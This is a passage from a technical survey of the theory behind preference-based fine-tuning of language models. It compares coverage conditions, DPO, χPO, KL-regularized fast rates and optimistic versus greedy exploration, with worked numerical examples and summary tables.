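For text, a policy that always gives one particular response has an extremely large C. But picking the best of 16 samples from the reference policy makes any response at most 16 times as likely, so that policy has a C of at most 16. Single-policy coverage can therefore support a useful guarantee for a language model even when all-policy coverage is too poor to support one.

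### Why DPO needs the stronger condition

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure of coverage, the largest ratio π/π_ref over all prompts and responses. It proves that DPO can fail unless this ratio is bounded for every policy.

Their proof uses three responses, and the reference policy gives only the first two. Comparisons of those two fix the ratio of their probabilities but don't limit the probability of the third. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even if the implicit rewards on the data are nearly right in absolute terms. If the implicit rewards of the first two responses are both too low by 0.1 and β is 0.1, those responses have a total probability of e^(−1), or 37%, and the third gets the other 63%. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so the penalized value is minus infinity. Expected reward without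 the penalty would fall by a limited amount. A real language model gives every response some probability, which makes the divergence finite but possibly very large.

Two-stage training applies the KL penalty to responses the policy generates, so it would penalize the third response directly. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, and the data only have to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage training would also fail if the scores had no limit.

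The weaker condition is still demanding. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, and a policy can raise one response's probability from one in a million to 10%, a factor of 100,000, with a divergence of only 1.06.

Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty from unlabelled responses generated by the current policy. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. Its win rates were still below those reported for PPO. The results fit the theory, but they don't show how much of DPO's disadvantage came from poorly covered responses.

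Good coverage alone doesn't make DPO reliable, as its failure in the three-response class showed.

### Pessimism and the chi-squared penalty

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by a low estimate of its value, which is lower where the data are scarce. In the opening example, B might have reward 0, so the learner chooses A. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the resulting guarantee depends only on how much the learner underestimates the comparison policy's value, as with the variance penalty of Swaminathan and Joachims.

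Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty based on C(π), which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence as they define it. To see why this works, let ε be the root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's responses, and suppose the learner maximizes the policy's value under the fitted reward model minus βC(π).

1. The fitted value of the learned policy is too high by at most ε√C, and the penalty subtracts βC. For every C, the difference ε√C − βC is at most ε²/(4β).
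2. The penalized estimate for a comparison policy with coverage C° is too low by at most ε√C° + βC°.
3. The regret is at most the sum of these two errors, and β = ε/(2√C°) makes the sum equal to 2ε√C°.

The regret bound no longer depends on the learned policy's own coverage. For a comparison policy with C° = 16 and ε = 0.02, the regret is at most 0.16, regardless of which other policies are in the class.

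A KL penalty can't replace the penalty βC because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The policy that raised a one-in-a-million response to 10% has C of about 10,000, so an error of 0.02 on the data could become an error of 2 for that policy. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be only 0.11, while βC would be about 1,000.

The training method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clipping the fitted reward difference. The logarithm comes from adding a KL penalty to the χ² penalty. The KL penalty keeps every probability positive, so a formula like DPO's still holds. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimum under both penalties raises no probability by more than a factor of order 1 + R/β, whereas under KL alone the factor can reach exp(R/β).

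For any comparison policy π°, the regret bound is of order

e^(2R) · V · √( C(π°) log(M/δ) / n ),

where M is the number of policies, V limits the implicit reward differences and δ is the permitted failure probability. The regret counts reward alone. The comparison policy can be any policy, but the class must contain the optimum under both penalties. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, like the exponential factor in the DPO bound of Viano and colleagues.

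Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. With 100 labelled pairs, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time, a worthless one 49% of the time, and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The table shows what happens if the learner then guesses wrong, with regret measured against always giving the safe response.

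| β | DPO: probability of the bad rare response | DPO: regret | χPO: probability of the bad rare response | χPO: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.50 | 5.1% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.30 | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.08 | 1.7% | 0.11 |

With the best β for each method, the regret is about 0.08 for DPO and 0.02 for χPO, so DPO is tolerable here if the trainer happens to choose β well. Huang and colleagues use a more complex example to prove that sometimes no β works for DPO.

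χPO also needs a suitable β, which depends on the unknown coverage of the comparison policy. Without that knowledge, the bound grows with C instead of √C. The penalty is also severe for long responses. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, the limit on the probability ratio is around 100, which a 128-token response reaches when its tokens become 3.7% likelier on average.

Later work extends single-policy guarantees to other settings. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study linear rewards when some labels are corrupted or randomized for privacy. Their bound for a pessimistic learner depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, while their bound for a greedy learner requires an accurate estimate of the whole reward parameter. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) treats sequences of decisions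 and allows the data to come from a policy other than the reference policy, as happens when a public dataset contains other models' responses.

### Why the KL penalty speeds up learning

The KL penalty is a weak form of pessimism, but it makes regret fall faster if the definition of regret includes the penalty. There are two reasons.

First, the penalized optimum can't move arbitrarily far from the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and R, the exponential formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). This holds for every reward function in that range, so data from the reference policy cover every policy that could be optimal, with C at most exp(R/β).

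The second is curvature. If π is the optimum for a fitted reward with a small error e, its shortfall β KL(π ‖ π\*) from the penalized optimum π\* is approximately

Var(e) / (2β),

where the variance is over responses from π\*. In the earlier example with a plain and a helpful response, take β = 1 and suppose that the reward model overrates the helpful response by 0.1. The penalized regret is only 0.0012.

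The squared error of a reward fitted to n labels usually shrinks like 1/n, so penalized regret does too. Reaching a regret of ε then takes on the order of 1/ε labels instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) were the first to prove the faster 1/ε rate with coverage of only the penalized optimum, in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*. Earlier results either required all-policy coverage to get the 1/ε rate or assumed single-policy coverage and got the slower 1/ε² rate. The 2025 method fits a reward function, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each response's score, and then applies the exponential formula. It needs on the order of D²/(βε) samples, where D² measures coverage, and it requires the true reward to belong to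 the fitted class.

Their measure of coverage is how far two reward functions in the class can disagree about a response when they nearly agree on the data. A response that never appears in the data can still be well covered if every reward function in the class scores it much like the responses that do appear.

Zhao and colleagues also give a lower bound proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so the fast rate begins only when ε is below β. With β = 0.01 and a target of ε = 0.05, 1/(βε) is 2,000 and 1/ε² is 400, so the penalty is too weak to help.

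*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Wu and others, obtains the 1/ε rate without any allowance for uncertainty. It applies the exponential formula directly to the fitted reward and relies on the limited probability ratios for coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1, this introduces a constant of order exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,026 for β = 0.1. Pessimism replaces this exponential constant with a polynomial in 1/β. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that pessimism also gives the 1/ε rate when the two policies in the KL penalty are swapped, although that penalty lacks the uniform curvature used in the usual argument.

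### Exploring optimistically or greedily

When the learner can collect new labels, caution about unfamiliar responses may stop it from discovering good ones. The traditional remedy is optimism, which favours responses that might be good, given the data so far.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build optimism into the reward fit. Their method, VPO, maximizes the likelihood of the labels plus α times the best penalized value achievable under the fitted reward. It therefore favors the reward function with the higher achievable value when two fit the labels equally well. Adding a constant to every reward would raise this value without changing the fit, so they require the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. The method then reduces to the DPO loss with an extra term that moves probability away from the calibration policy's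 responses.

For a fixed dataset, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the extra term, which makes the method pessimistic. Their offline bound falls like 1/√n, but it contains a term for how well the data cover the learned policy, so it isn't a pure single-policy guarantee.

When the reward is linear in known features, the online version of VPO has a cumulative penalized regret of order exp(2B + B/β)√T over T rounds, where B limits the size of the reward parameters. In a simulation with ten responses, VPO had slightly higher regret than a greedy method for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. When the researchers trained a language model to summarize posts, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but eventually overtook it.

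*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reduces the growth of regret from √T to log T without optimism. In each round, the learner samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, adds the label to its data and refits. The KL penalty keeps the policy exploring, because no response's probability can fall below exp(−1/β) times its reference probability. In the paper's simulations, this method performed about as well as optimistic ones. The regret counts only the current policy's response, though a user who compares the two also has to read the reference policy's response.

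The constant exp(1/β) appears here too. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,026, and ignoring all other factors, 22,026 log T doesn't fall below √T until T is about 340 billion. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimism can avoid this constant. Its bound for the KL penalty grows with (1/β) log T, and similar bounds hold for a family of other penalties. But the learner has to calculate how uncertain each response's reward is in every round, which may be impractical for a language model. A second algorithm in the paper avoids this calculation and has a final penalized regret of order 1/T. In both papers, the log T bounds include a measure of the reward class's complexity that can also grow with log T.

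Without the KL penalty, no method can achieve logarithmic regret in general. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, proves that for linear rewards with d features, every algorithm has a cumulative regret of at least order d√T on some problem. Jia's method matches this bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. The regret in these results counts reward alone and compares each policy with the best one in the class, as in-class regret does.

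Kang proves that total regret can stay bounded however long training lasts, provided regret is measured at temperature zero, where only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest counts. The proof assumes that, for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The chance of ranking the wrong response first then falls exponentially with the number of labels, so the expected regrets have a finite sum. With a fixed dataset, reaching a regret of ε takes only about log(1/ε) comparisons. But the margin assumption is hard to accept for text, where changing one comma can produce a response that is almost as good. The policy also keeps sampling at random during training, so this regret doesn't measure the quality of the responses that users see.

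The table summarizes these results. It omits logarithmic factors except log T, as well as most constants.

| Method | Regret | Compared with | Penalty counted? | What the fitted class must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO (Huang and colleagues) | √(C/n) | Any policy with coverage C | No | The optimum under both penalties |
| Pessimistic reward fit (Zhao and colleagues) | D²/(βn) | Penalized optimum | Yes | The true reward |
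| Greedy sampling (Wu and others, 2025) | exp(1/β)/n offline; exp(1/β) log T in total online | Penalized optimum | Yes | The true reward |
| VPO (Cen and colleagues) | exp(2B + B/β)√T in total | Penalized optimum | Yes | The true reward, linear in known features |
| Optimism with general penalties (Wu and colleagues, 2026) | (1/β) log T in total, for KL | Penalized optimum | Yes | The true reward |
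| Optimization without a penalty (Jia) | d√T in total | Best policy in the class | No | The true reward, linear in known features |
| Greedy reward fit (Kang) | Bounded total | Best single response | No | The true reward, with a margin throughout the class |

### The reward lost to the penalty

The fast rates measure how quickly a learner approaches the penalized optimum, but they don't include the reward lost at that optimum because of the penalty. The next table shows this loss for the plain and helpful responses, whose reference probabilities are 80% and 20%.

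| β | Probability of the helpful response | Reward lost by the penalized optimum | exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.60 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.35 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 0.07 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.0002 | 22,026 |

With β = 1, a learner can have almost no penalized regret and still miss 0.60 of the available reward. For any comparison policy π°, the regret in reward alone satisfies

J(π°) − J(π̂) ≤ penalized regret of π̂ + β KL(π° ‖ π_ref).

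To keep each term on the right below ε, the trainer can set β to ε/KL(π° ‖ π_ref). The pessimistic method needs about 1/(βε) labels, which then becomes KL(π° ‖ π_ref)/ε², so the guarantee returns to the slower rate. If π° always gives the helpful response and ε is 0.01, the method needs about 16,000 labels, compared with 100 from 1/ε alone.

In this example, exp(1/β) greatly overstates the difficulty for small β, because no policy can make the helpful response more than five times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The factor can be realistic when the best response is rare. Suppose the best response has a reference probability of one in a trillion and all the others are worse by 1. The penalized optimum gives it half the probability only if exp(1/β) is about a trillion. The reference policy would also have to generate about a trillion responses before this one was likely to appear.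 A learner can avoid needing that many samples only if its reward model generalizes correctly from similar responses, which is the kind of coverage that Zhao and colleagues' measure allows for.
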